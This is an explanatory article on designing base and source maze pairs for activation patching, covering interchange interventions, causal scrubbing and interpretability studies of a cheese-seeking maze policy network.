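# Constructing base and source grid-world pairs for patching search state

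## Grid mazes, search state and interchange interventions

A maze-solving neural network takes a maze with a start and a goal and outputs a route or a next move. It is much harder to establish how the network found a route than to check that the route is right. The network may run something like a textbook search, keeping a record of the cells it has reached and the cells it has yet to try, or it may rely on shortcuts that happen to work on its training mazes. Interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, offers a fairly direct test. A researcher copies some of the network's activations (the numbers its units compute on a given input) from a run on one maze into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the search algorithm.

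The result depends a good deal on which two mazes the researcher picks. The second maze can be a copy of the first with one small edit, or a random maze that matches the first on one chosen variable. Alternatively, both can be handmade levels with two known routes.

### Mazes and breadth-first search

A grid maze is a rectangle of square cells with walls between some neighbouring cells. Its *layout* is the arrangement of walls and passages, without the start or the goal. Many experiments use *loop-free* mazes, in which exactly one path joins any two cells, so the maze is a tree in graph terms. *Self-Supervised Amortized Neural Operators for Optimal Control* (2025) calls this a "perfect maze" and describes a common way to make one. The generator starts in a random cell, steps to a random unvisited neighbour, removes the wall between the two, and repeats from the new cell. At a dead end, it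 backs up until it finds a cell with an unvisited neighbour. It stops once it has visited every cell.

Breadth-first search explores a maze outward from the start, nearest cells first. Its *frontier* is a queue of cells it has discovered but not yet expanded. Expanding a cell means taking it off the front of the queue, looking at its open neighbours, and adding any new ones to the back. Expanded cells go into the *visited set*, although some programmers mark a cell as visited when it is discovered. Each discovered cell also keeps a *parent pointer* to the cell from which the search reached it, so once the search finds the goal, the pointers lead back along a shortest route. *Search state* means everything the algorithm holds partway through a run, including the frontier, visited set and parent pointers.

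*Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026), which trains transformers on 8×8 loop-free mazes, writes breadth-first search as a list of cells in order of discovery. One of its example traces starts in the top left corner, then lists the two cells one step away, then three cells two steps away. Each maze had to have a solution path of at least 12 cells and at least three expanded cells off that path. The second condition matters for detecting search because in a maze that is one long corridor, with the start at one end, breadth-first and depth-first search expand the same cells in the same order, and neither has any alternatives to track.

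A much smaller maze is enough to show how the pieces fit. It has a centre cell J and four arms of two cells each:

```
            N2
            N1
   W2  W1   J   E1  E2
            S1
            S2
```

Examples on this maze are reasoning by hand about what an algorithm would do. They are not reported experiments.

Suppose the search starts at J and looks at neighbours in the order north, east, south, west. After the first expansion, the visited set is {J} and the frontier is N1, E1, S1, W1, each with J as its parent. The second expansion takes N1 off the frontier and adds N2 at the back. The third takes off E1 and adds E2. If E2 is the goal, the parent pointers run from E2 to E1 to J, and the route is east, east.

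### The value map

A second family of algorithms works from the goal instead. A *value map* assigns a number to every cell, here the distance to the goal in steps. The algorithm holds the goal at 0 and applies the same update to every other cell until nothing changes:

$$V(\text{cell}) = 1 + \min_{n\,\in\,\text{open neighbours}} V(n), \qquad V(\text{goal}) = 0.$$

Take the plus-shaped maze with its goal at E2, and begin with infinity everywhere else. If all cells update at once, the first sweep gives E1 the value 1. The second gives J a 2, the third gives N1, S1 and W1 a 3, and the fourth gives the ends of those three arms a 4. A fifth sweep changes nothing, so the map is finished:

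```
            4
            3
    4   3   2   1   0
            3
            4
```

To find a route from any cell, the algorithm steps to the open neighbour with the smallest value and repeats.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, often uses a discounted value that shrinks by a constant factor with each extra step from the goal, so cells nearer the goal have higher values. Using this value instead of distance makes little difference to the route. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that the optimal value in its grid worlds is a monotonic function of distance, so maps of value and distance put neighbouring cells in the same order of preference.

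### Swapping one part of a run

A researcher who suspects that some group of activations holds the value map can train a probe, a small model, to predict the map from those activations. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) gives this limitation as the reason for activation patching, which replaces activations from one input with those from another and measures the change in behaviour.

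An *interchange intervention* is activation patching that tests a prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalizes it. The researcher runs the network on one input, the *base*, and replaces some of its activations with those from another input, the *source*. The researcher also makes the same swap in the algorithm that supposedly describes the network.

Stanford AI Lab explains the procedure using a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. The base is [1, 3, 5], with partial sum 4 and output 9. The source is [4, 5, 6], with partial sum 9 and output 15. Putting the source's partial sum into the base calculation gives 9 + 5 = 14, which is not the correct total for either input. The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly hold the partial sum from the network's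 source run into its base run. If the network now outputs 14, that is evidence that those activations hold the partial sum.

For the plus-shaped maze, let both runs start at J and let the output be the first move. The base has its goal at E2 and the source has its goal at N2. The test goes like this:

1. Run the algorithm on the source and keep its finished value map, in which N2 is 0, N1 is 1, J is 2, and E1, S1 and W1 are 3.
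2. Run the algorithm on the base, but overwrite its finished map with the source's before it picks a move. The smallest value next to J is now at N1, so the algorithm moves north.
3. Run the network on the source and save the activations that supposedly hold the map.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite the same activations with the saved ones, and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Compare the two moves.

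The move in step 2 is the *counterfactual answer*, the output the hypothesised algorithm gives for the base after the swap. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the term "counterfactual label" for this. North is informative because it is a bad move in the base maze, where the goal is still at E2. A network that solves the base correctly would go east unless the copied activations changed its move.

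### Interchange accuracy and the choice of pairs

One pair proves little, so researchers run many and report the share that come out as predicted. For $n$ pairs of a base $b_i$ and a source $s_i$, write $N(b_i, s_i)$ for the output of the patched network and $A(b_i, s_i)$ for the counterfactual answer. Then

$$\text{interchange accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N(b_i, s_i) = A(b_i, s_i)\,\big],$$

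where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. Papers usually call this interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) makes explicit in its version of the formula that "agree" needs a definition for each task. For mazes, the researcher has to decide whether matching the first move is enough or the whole route must match. Loop-free mazes help because they have only one route between start and goal. A maze with loops can have two equally short routes, in which case the algorithm's tie-breaking rule becomes part of the hypothesis, even if the researcher didn't intend it.

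The formula contains no rule for choosing the pairs. Geiger and colleagues define the accuracy as an expected value over a probability distribution of interventions, which the researcher supplies. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) states that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. This hardly matters when a task is small enough to test every pair. The worked example in *Causal Abstraction* has 81 possible inputs, hence 6,561 pairs of base and source, and a computer can check them all. Mazes have far too many pairs for that. *Library of Layers* used 7.2 million distinct 8×8 mazes for training, and those alone would make about 52 trillion ordered pairs. Any accuracy figure for a maze network therefore comes from a tiny, deliberately chosen fraction of the possible pairs, and it holds only for pairs of the kind the researcher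 tested.

In the plus-shaped maze, a poor selection of pairs can give a useless patch a perfect score. If the start is at W2, at the end of the western arm, and the goals of base and source are any other cells, the first move is always east into W1, because W2 has no other exit. A researcher who patches activations that have nothing to do with the search will then measure an interchange accuracy of 100%, because the network still solves the base and moves east, which is also the counterfactual answer. With the start at J and both goals drawn at random from the eight arm cells, the same patch on the same network scores 25%, since a quarter of the pairs have both goals in the same arm. It scores zero if the researcher keeps only pairs with goals in different arms.

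When the source is identical to the base, interchange accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task, as Geiger and colleagues point out. Chang and colleagues take even a high score on well-chosen pairs as support for the proposed match on the evaluated pairs, not as proof that the network implements the algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, gives a similar caveat about patching in general and adds that the method is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way.

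### How far published work goes

Several groups have read something like search state out of a network without swapping it. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) studied a model that works on graph problems by passing vectors back into itself instead of writing out its steps. It compared each of these vectors with the vectors for the graph's nodes and found frontier nodes noticeably closer than other reachable nodes, which looks like breadth-first search. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) re-examined such breadth-first readings and argued that visible structure is not enough to identify the mechanism. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* trained probes on the language model GPT-OSS-20B and decoded the agent's distance to the goal with a mean error of about three steps. Distances from neighbouring open cells differ by exactly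 one step, so an estimate that coarse could not choose between them, though the error may come from the probe rather than the model.

Other studies change a model's internal state and predict the result. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) did this with a transformer that navigates a taxi through a street network. Each test used two intersections that were one move from the same goal but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at the first, the experimenters subtracted that intersection's vector from the activations and added the vector for the second. At the best settings, the model's next move was the one that reaches the goal from the second intersection in 93% of 200 scenes. Requiring different moves is good design because an ineffective edit could not be mistaken for a success. But the edit changes the taxi's represented position, not a search frontier or a value map.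 In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) steered an agent's plans with vectors learned by probes. Work on a network that guides a mouse to cheese has swapped goal-tracking channels between mazes.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports the largest transplant of state between mazes. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a network of about 27 million parameters that refines its answer over repeated steps. It keeps a low-level state that updates often and a high-level state that updates less often. On 250 pairs of 30×30 mazes, Rodrigues and Kang replaced one of these states with the corresponding state from a different maze. Without any patch, the network drew a valid path in 92% of cases. Replacing the low-level state from step 4 onward lowered that rate by 43 to 56 percentage points,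 depending on the step. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the final step, where it lowered the rate by 26 points.

Setting the low-level state to zero at a single step never reduced performance by more than 4.5 points. Another maze's state does far more damage, which is decent evidence that the low-level state carries information about the particular maze. It is not yet evidence of search, because Rodrigues and Kang swapped the whole state, without isolating a frontier or value map, and measured how often the path broke. A path can break because the network followed the other maze's map or because the unfamiliar values disrupted its computation. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to predict the patched network's route beforehand.

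A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that swaps a frontier or a value map between systematically built pairs of mazes. The search did not cover older papers or forum posts, so an earlier example may exist.

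## Changing one thing: pairs that differ in a single edit

A *minimal pair* is a base and a source that differ in one edit, such as a moved goal or one changed wall. Researchers who patch language models often build pairs the same way. For example, *PatchLens* (2026) uses two prompts that differ only in the landmark. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

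### What a single edit guarantees

A trained network with fixed weights normally computes the same activations each time it runs on the same maze. So if two mazes differ only in the position of the goal, a researcher can attribute every difference between their activations to that change without statistics. Two unrelated mazes differ in their walls, start, goal and route length. When Rodrigues and Kang moved state from one maze to another and the paths broke, any of these differences could have been the cause.

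A person can also check the expected answer by eye. These are the finished value maps of the plus-shaped maze for two positions of the goal:

```
     goal at N2               goal at E2

         0                        4
         1                        3
   4  3  2  3  4            4  3  2  1  0
         3                        3
         4                        4
```

Only four of the nine values change, all in the northern and eastern arms. With the start at J, the first move changes from north to east. If a grid of activations holds these distances cell by cell, it should be the same in both runs at J and along the other two arms. This is a more demanding prediction than a changed move. Anyone can check the distances against the drawing, which would also quickly reveal a bug in the code for the hypothesised algorithm.

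A single edit guarantees what caused a difference in activations, but not what that difference represents. Moving the goal changes two cells of the image, the value map, the route and the first move, and a given activation may reflect any of these. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of language models answering multiple-choice questions, notes that in activation patching the altered input essentially defines the task. The study uses two kinds of edit, one to the symbol of the correct option and one to its content. A researcher who made only one of these edits would be studying only one of the two variables.

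### One wall and channel 121

The best maze example uses a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese. The network takes a small colour image of the whole maze as input and has no memory between moves. It has 15 convolutional layers, each of which outputs a stack of grids called channels. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner instead.

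*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 Alignment Forum post, looks for the parts of the network responsible for this. Its author made two mazes that differ in a single wall position. To reach the cheese, the mouse should go up in one maze and right in the other. An activation with the same value in both mazes cannot carry that distinction, so the author looked for activations that differed. Some activations vary a lot between any two mazes, so the post suggests comparing each activation's difference in the pair with how much it varies over a batch of random mazes.

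Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer stood out. The author summed its activations, which are never negative at that point, for the two mazes and their rotated copies. The sums were 36.7 and 35.3 in the two versions where the path to the cheese led up, and much lower in the other six, with values such as 1.9 and a maximum of 10.4. Rotation moves the altered wall to other parts of the image, so the activations of a channel that merely reacted to one spot would not have stayed high only when the path led up.

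Two mazes and their rotations can't show that the pattern holds generally, so the author tested random 25×25 mazes, 1,000 with the cheese in its training region and 1,000 with it elsewhere. In both sets, the path to the cheese tended to lead up when the sum was high. The relationship was much stronger in the training region, where the path almost certainly led up if the sum was above 30.

The author then used only mazes with a sum above 30, again 1,000 of each kind, and put the mouse on the *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the top right corner separate.

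| | Cheese in training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese is up, mouse goes up | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| Corner is up, mouse goes up | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| Cheese is up, mouse goes another way | 0% | 4.4% |
| Corner is up, mouse goes another way | 0.3% | 0.5% |

With the cheese outside its training region, the mouse still went up in 95% of cases, although the path to the cheese led up in only 39%. So a high sum goes with moving up, whether or not the path to the cheese leads up. The original pair could not have shown this, because in both mazes the upward path was also the path to the cheese. The comparison is imperfect because the author did not control for distance. Decision squares are closer, on average, to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in its training region.

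All of this is correlation. For a causal test, the author set channel 121 to zero and put the cheese in the bottom right corner, where the mouse seldom needs to go up. These mazes were 15×15 because the mouse very rarely finds cheese in that corner of a 25×25 maze. Over 1,000 mazes, the mouse found the cheese in 52% with the channel zeroed and in 40% with the network intact. In 15.7% of mazes only the modified network found it, and in 3.5% only the original did, which is too lopsided to be luck. (The published shares add up to 98%, but the missing 2% could not reverse the result.)

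The author concludes that high values in the channel make the mouse go up. The experiment is good evidence that the channel affects where the mouse goes, but counting upward moves would have tested that conclusion more directly than counting cheeses. Zeroing also suits only some channels. Channel 121 is often close to zero anyway, whereas channel 7 ranges from about 20 to 55, so zeroing it creates a state the network never normally produces. Much of the mouse's behaviour also depends on channels other than 121. When the author zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important in the original pair, behaviour changed a lot, but the mouse would still have reached the cheese.

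The author used the minimal pair to find the channel. The causal evidence came from *ablation* (switching a component off) and from different mazes. The author reports no interchange intervention, which would involve copying the channel from the "up" maze into a run on the "right" maze and predicting a move up.

### Subtracting the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, used single edits on the same network to build vectors that steer it. Their *cheese vector* compares a maze with and without its cheese:

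$$\text{cheese vector} = \mathrm{Activ}(m, c, \text{start}) - \mathrm{Activ}(m, \varnothing, \text{start}).$$

Here $m$ is the layout, $c$ is the position of the cheese, $\varnothing$ means no cheese, and $\mathrm{Activ}$ stands for the 32,768 activations of a layer about halfway through the network. The mouse is at its starting square in both runs. The experimenters subtracted this vector from the layer's activations wherever the mouse stood. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of the move towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the vector had almost no effect.

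Simple algebra accounts for some of this. Write $A_c$ for the activations with cheese and $A_\varnothing$ for those without. At the starting square, subtraction gives

$$A_c - (A_c - A_\varnothing) = A_\varnothing,$$

so the network has to behave exactly as if the cheese were absent. Addition gives $2A_c - A_\varnothing$, which need not match the activations of any maze. The subtraction is therefore informative only at other squares, where this identity no longer holds. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's earlier forum post, makes the point about other squares and describes a useful control. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent instead of turning it away from the cheese.

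Peli Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place in the image. If the network already detects the cheese there, strengthening that signal by adding the vector might well have no effect. This proposal fits Mini and colleagues' finding that a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. But in a few mazes, subtracting the vector did not have the same effect as removing the cheese. Turner, who supervised the project, also reports in *Maze-solving agents* (2023) that adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze for another of Langosco's networks.

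The same post introduces the *top-right vector*, which comes from editing the layout. One maze has a corridor to the extreme top right corner, and the other has walls in its place. The mouse and the cheese stay where they are. (The paper's formula also removes the cheese from one maze, which would make this a double edit.) The vector is the activations with the corridor minus those without it. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner in a range of mazes. Subtracting it did almost nothing, which Turner could not explain. At 20 times the normal strength, the vector pushed the mouse down and left instead.

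A top-right vector from a very small maze drew the mouse to the centre of a larger one. Small mazes sit in the middle of the image with padding around them, so the vector may mark a place in the image rather than a corner of the maze. We can't tell which from the pair that produced it, because the corridor changed both at once. A commenter on the team's earlier post raised a similar doubt about channel 55, which Grietzer had found by looking through the channels that the cheese vector affected. The channel might simply encode where the cheese is, rather than being part of the network's motivation to seek it. Removing the cheese can't separate these explanations either, because it changes both the cheese's location and the motivation to seek it.

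### When the expected answer is the source's own

The main objection to minimal pairs is that the counterfactual answer is often the same as the source's answer. In the plus-shaped maze with the start at J, suppose the goal is at N2 in the base and at E2 in the source. The counterfactual answer is east, the same as in the source. If the researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold the map from the source into the base, the network may go east as predicted, but it would also do so if those activations held only the decision to go east.

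A *whole-layer swap*, a control that copies every activation of a layer from the source, also scores perfectly here. If the later layers depend only on that layer, the rest of the computation is the same as in the source run, so the network gives the source's answer whether it searches, follows a memorised rule or does anything else.

A value map depends only on the layout and the goal. If the base and source share a layout and a start, the algorithm reads the source's map from the source's own starting cell, so it must give the source's answer. This holds for any maze, given a fixed rule for ties, and for the whole route as well as the first move. Suppose the network solves every source, and let $d$ be the share of pairs whose counterfactual answer differs from the source's own. A whole-layer swap then has an interchange accuracy of $1-d$. For pairs that differ only in the goal, $d=0$, so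 the accuracy is 1, and testing more of these pairs can't lower it.

Channel 121 is an example of this risk. The author found it with a pair in which both the route and the next move changed, and tests in more mazes linked it to the move. Its high values also appear only around the mouse, whereas a stored route would probably produce high values further along the path. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes direction channels in a Sokoban network whose activity extends over planned squares in two chains, one forward from a box and one backward from its target. When the experimenters forced the negative activations at nearby wall squares to be positive, the network failed to backtrack and tried to connect the chains through the wall. A direction channel can therefore represent a plan or only the next move, and a minimal pair can pick out either kind.

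*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* ran into a related problem with the language model GPT-OSS-20B. It used pairs of grid worlds in which only the agent or only the goal had moved. The two worlds had no optimal action in common, and the model chose an optimal action in both before any patching. Patching one layer at a time, at three different layers, never changed the action in 456 runs, while patching all of the model's layers always changed it. But overwriting that much of the model's state could change the action whether or not the model keeps a map. The action stayed the same in all 144 runs of a control where it should have. This suggests that patching does not disrupt the model, though a patch with no effect would give the same result.

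### Finding candidates and testing them

Defenders of minimal pairs can accept all of this and reply that the pairs are for locating candidates, which other pairs then test. A layer may have tens of thousands of activations, and two runs are often enough to pick out a few channels worth examining. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on the MIB benchmark, separates the two jobs. In one track, entrants look for the components that matter, and an answer succeeds if changing everything else barely affects the model's predictions. In the other, they look for a component that plays the role of a particular variable in a causal model, so intervening on the component must have the same effect as intervening on the variable.

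The work on channels 121 and 55 followed roughly this order. The team later tested channel 55 and ten other cheese-tracking channels using activations from random mazes.

I think the reply is right, so far as it goes.

A narrow patch is informative even when only the goal differs. If copying three channels turns the mouse east as reliably as copying the whole layer, those channels contain enough information to switch the choice, whatever form that information takes. Another minimal pair can narrow down the form. With the start at J, moving the goal from E1 to E2 changes every value in the map but leaves the first move east. Activations that differ between these two runs must reflect something other than the first move, but that could be the goal's position rather than a map.

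To test what a candidate holds, the researcher needs a pair of mazes for which the answer predicted after patching differs from both mazes' original answers. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) does this with a single edit in a task where a language model names the larger of two numbers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the source is (90, 60), with answer 90, and the base is (30, 60), with answer 60. Patching a state from the source into the base makes the model answer 30, the smaller number in the base, so the patch transferred the position of the larger number rather than the number 90. The study scores 30 against 60 because a patch that only reinserted 90 could not raise the score of 30.

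Moving only the goal can never produce such an answer for a value map, but moving the start as well can. Keep the source with its start at J and its goal at E2, and let the base start at N1 with its goal at N2. The possible results are now easy to tell apart:

- If the patch has no effect, the network goes north, as it normally would in the base.
- If the patch carries a stored action, or copies the whole layer, the network tries to go east, into a wall.
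- If the patch carries the value map, the network goes south, because J has the value 2 and N2 has the value 4.

The drawback is that two things now differ, so a difference in activations no longer has a single cause. Even if the network moved south, it might have received only the new goal's position and worked out the route afterwards.

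## Random source mazes matched on one variable

Moving the goal while keeping the same walls changes both the goal's position and the value map, so such a pair can't separate their effects. Changing the walls while keeping the goal in place changes the value map but not the goal's position. A *matched donor* is a source maze drawn at random except for one variable, here the goal's position, which must match the base's. If some activations carry only the goal's position, copying them from any matched donor into the base should change nothing, however different the donor's walls are.

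Two mazes of four cells are enough to see this. Both have the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right. The lines are passages and the numbers are distances to the goal:

```
      base             source

    1 --- 0           3     0
    |                 |     |
    2 --- 3           2 --- 1
```

In the base, the algorithm goes north, because the cell above the start has the value 1 and the cell to its right, a dead end, has the value 3. Suppose the researcher copies some activations from the source. If they carry only the goal's position, the network should still go north. If they carry the value map, it should go east into the dead end, because the source's map has a 1 there. (This is reasoning by hand, not an experiment.)

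A researcher could easily build this pair deliberately, but a random donor is a broader test of whether the activations depend only on the goal. A single edit tests for one other dependence. A random donor changes most of the walls and the length of the route at once, so it may reveal a dependence on any of these features, including one that the researcher never thought of. The copied activations are also values that the network actually produces, unlike zeros or random noise. *MIB* cites several earlier studies that favour patching for this reason.

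### Causal scrubbing

The test comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about which part of the network computes what. In Redwood's example, the input includes three numbers. One part of the network supposedly checks whether the first number is greater than 3, another part does the same for the second number, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the first part's activation on one input should work just as well in a run on the other. The third number supposedly doesn't matter, so any activation that depends only on it can come from any input.

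The full method works backwards from the output and makes all such replacements in the same run, drawing each donor at random from the inputs that agree on the relevant variable. It then measures how much of the network's performance survives. Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. Two partial explanations preserved 88% and 84% of the performance, and a more specific one that combined them preserved 72%. A co-author later commented that he didn't really know what such numbers mean, or whether they were good or bad.

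Causal scrubbing differs from an interchange intervention mainly in its prediction. Every donor has the same value as the base for the variable under test, so the prediction is always that behaviour stays the same. An interchange intervention can also use donors with a different value, in which case the predicted answer may change. Causal scrubbing also has a rule for choosing donors, which interchange interventions lack.

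If the researcher copies only a few activations, a prediction of no change can hold simply because the network ignores them. The full method guards against this by also randomizing whatever the explanation leaves out, so performance should fall sharply if the explanation has missed the parts that matter. A simpler safeguard is to add source mazes with a different goal and check that the behaviour changes.

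Donors matched on one variable also match on everything that variable determines. Redwood Research warns that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the data. In a maze, the goal's position determines its straight-line distance from the top right corner. Activations that carry only this distance would pass a test with same-goal donors, even though the distance alone doesn't determine the goal's position.

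The method also works only if matching donors exist. Matching on goal position is easy, because a maze generator can put the goal on a chosen square and then draw the walls. Matching on the whole value map is much harder, because unless the mazes are tiny, a random one will almost never share the base's map. If the hypothesis is that the activations carry the entire maze, the only matching donor is the base itself, so the test can't fail.

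### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues applied this idea to the network that steers a mouse to cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters, and its 100,000 training levels all had the cheese at the top right. The team took its cheese vector from a layer with 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly corresponds to the image of the maze. Looking through these grids, the team found 11 channels, including channel 55, whose positive values moved with the cheese.

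For the main test, the experimenters put the mouse at the decision square of a base maze. They ran the network on a different source maze, copied the activations of the 11 channels into the base run, and recorded whether the most probable action changed. Across 200 mazes, it changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different location in the source maze than in the base maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same location. The gap is much too large for chance, so the cheese's location affects what these channels contribute to the decision.

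A separate experiment on 30 mazes measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square, both for the 11 channels and, as a control, for 11 others picked at random.

| Channels copied | Donor has cheese in same location | Donor has cheese in random location |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly selected channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the donor's cheese mattered for the cheese-tracking channels but hardly at all for the others. This is the desired pattern, but the effect is smaller than at the decision squares. That may be partly because the measure averages over the whole maze, which can hide a large change at a few important squares. However, copying the cheese-tracking channels from a maze with the cheese in the right place disturbed the network more (0.88%) than copying random channels did. Mini and colleagues suggest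 that they may have selected channels with an unusually strong influence on actions in general.

The team also moved the represented cheese by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure how well this works, the experimenters removed the cheese and tried every free square as a target. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path:

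$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps to the target and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse takes the correct action at the $i$-th square on the path. On 13×13 mazes, the average probability was 0.647 with only channel 55 edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. These are probabilities per step, so even at 0.695 the chance of walking straight to a target ten steps away is under 3%. Targets far from the path to the top right corner were the hardest to reach.

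Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking cheese besides the 11 channels. They are probably right, but the edits may also have fallen short because they only crudely imitated what the channels normally contain, and the team tuned its +5.5 value on one maze. To settle this, a researcher could copy the 11 channels from a donor run on the base's own layout with the cheese moved to the target. Copying all 128 channels from that run would replace the whole layer and have the same effect as moving the cheese, so any shortfall with 11 channels would come from what the other 117 carry.

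### Changed actions and correct actions

The 40% measures how often the action changed, whether or not it changed to the right one, so it is not an interchange accuracy. A turn towards the donor's cheese and a turn back towards the start would count equally. The team's pictures of individual mazes show the mouse behaving as if the cheese were at the donor's location, but they don't show how often this happens.

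The measured rate of changed actions should be compared with the rate that a perfect transfer of the cheese's position would produce, not with 100%. Moving the cheese often leaves the correct action unchanged, because the old and new locations lie in the same direction from the decision square. Suppose the mouse always follows the cheese, and 60% of the donors have their cheese in the direction it already takes. A perfect transfer would then change the action in 40% of cases. If only 20% of donors have their cheese in that direction, a perfect transfer would change the action in 80% of cases, and the measured 40% would be a rather weak result.

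Without patching, the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes with a decision square. When the donor's cheese was at the bottom right, the patched mouse usually headed for the top right, much as the unpatched mouse often ignores real cheese far from that corner. If the unpatched mouse also heads for the top right when real cheese is at the bottom right, it would be a mistake to count this as a failed transfer.

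One more run per pair gives a fairer prediction. The researcher moves the cheese in the base to the donor's location, leaves the walls alone, and records what the unmodified network does. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) similarly takes the expected answers for language models from the model itself, including its wrong ones. For the mouse, this prediction would test whether the channels carry the cheese's position, regardless of what the network does with it. A test for a search algorithm still needs a prediction from that algorithm.

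The researcher can then drop every pair where the predicted action is the one the network already takes. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) applies this condition to its language-model pairs and counts how often the output flips to the predicted label. A patch with no effect would score zero on the remaining pairs, if the network's unpatched action is the one the researcher assumed when selecting them.

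The 11% supports a firmer conclusion than the 40%. If the 11 channels depended only on the cheese's position, patching from a source maze with the cheese in the same place would leave their values unchanged, so the action would never change. The channels must therefore also depend on something else, which sometimes affects the decision. Mini and colleagues accept this and describe the extra influence as weak. It need not be a meaningful variable. Walls near the cheese might shift the values slightly, and a small shift is enough to reverse the order of two almost equally probable actions.

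### Pairs with three different answers

Dropping pairs with an unchanged answer still leaves pairs in which the predicted action is also the source's own action. As with minimal pairs, changing both the start and the goal fixes this.

In the plus-shaped maze, let the base start at J with its goal at N2, so its answer is north. Let the source start at N2 with its goal at E2, so its first move is south, back towards the centre. Now replace only the base's value map with the source's:

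```
              4  (source starts here)
              3
      4   3   2   1   0
              3
              4
```

The base run is still at J, where the smallest neighbouring value is the 1 to the east. Neither maze gives east as its own answer. All four directions are open from J, so each possible move has a different explanation:

| Move from J | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| North | The patch had no effect |
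| South | The patch carried the source's chosen move, as a whole-layer swap would |
| East | The patch carried the value map, or at least the new goal's position |
| West | The patch disrupted the network |

The last row gives a rough measure of accidental successes. If a disrupted network moves in a random direction, it should go west about as often as it goes east by luck. With made-up numbers, 70% east and 3% west would suggest that few of the successes were accidental, while 35% east and 25% west would suggest that many could be. A real network may be biased toward one direction, so the researcher should rotate the mazes.

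Researchers have used three-answer pairs in other tasks since at least 2021. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a sum of three numbers as its example, similar to Stanford AI Lab's.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) builds its pairs in the opposite order, starting from the desired output. It draws a random target sequence, such as "b d a c", and a random set of positions, here the first and third. The base is the target with random symbols in those positions, and the source has random symbols in the others. The base might be "X d Y c" and the source "b 4 a 1". Each contains only part of the target, so if the patched network outputs "b d a c", it must have combined the two.

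For mazes, it is simpler to draw random pairs and keep the ones with three different answers. In the plus-shaped maze, suppose the base starts at J, both goals are drawn at random from the eight arm cells, and the source starts at any cell other than its own goal. Then 9 out of 32 pairs, or about 28%, have three different answers. Discarding the other 72% wastes little compute, because the algorithm can label every pair before the network runs. But the filter also affects where the base starts. A start with only one exit can never qualify, so the resulting accuracy describes the network's behaviour at squares where it has a choice.

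A move to the east still doesn't show whether the activations carry a value map or the goal's position. Muratore and Mathis point out that interchange accuracy checks only the answers the hypothesised algorithm produces, so two algorithms that give the same answers on every chosen pair get the same score. The donors from the beginning of this section, which have the same goal but different walls, can separate the two. If activations turn the mouse east in the three-answer test, but patching from donors with different walls doesn't change its behaviour, they probably carry the goal's position. If the mouse follows the donor's distances into dead ends, they carry something closer to a map.

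### Tracing a failure

With random donors, a failure has many possible causes. When a same-cheese donor changed the mouse's action, the walls and routes were both different, and we can't tell from the 11% figure alone which of these mattered. In the three-answer test, a wrong move could come from the change of start, the change of goal, or activations that mix the two.

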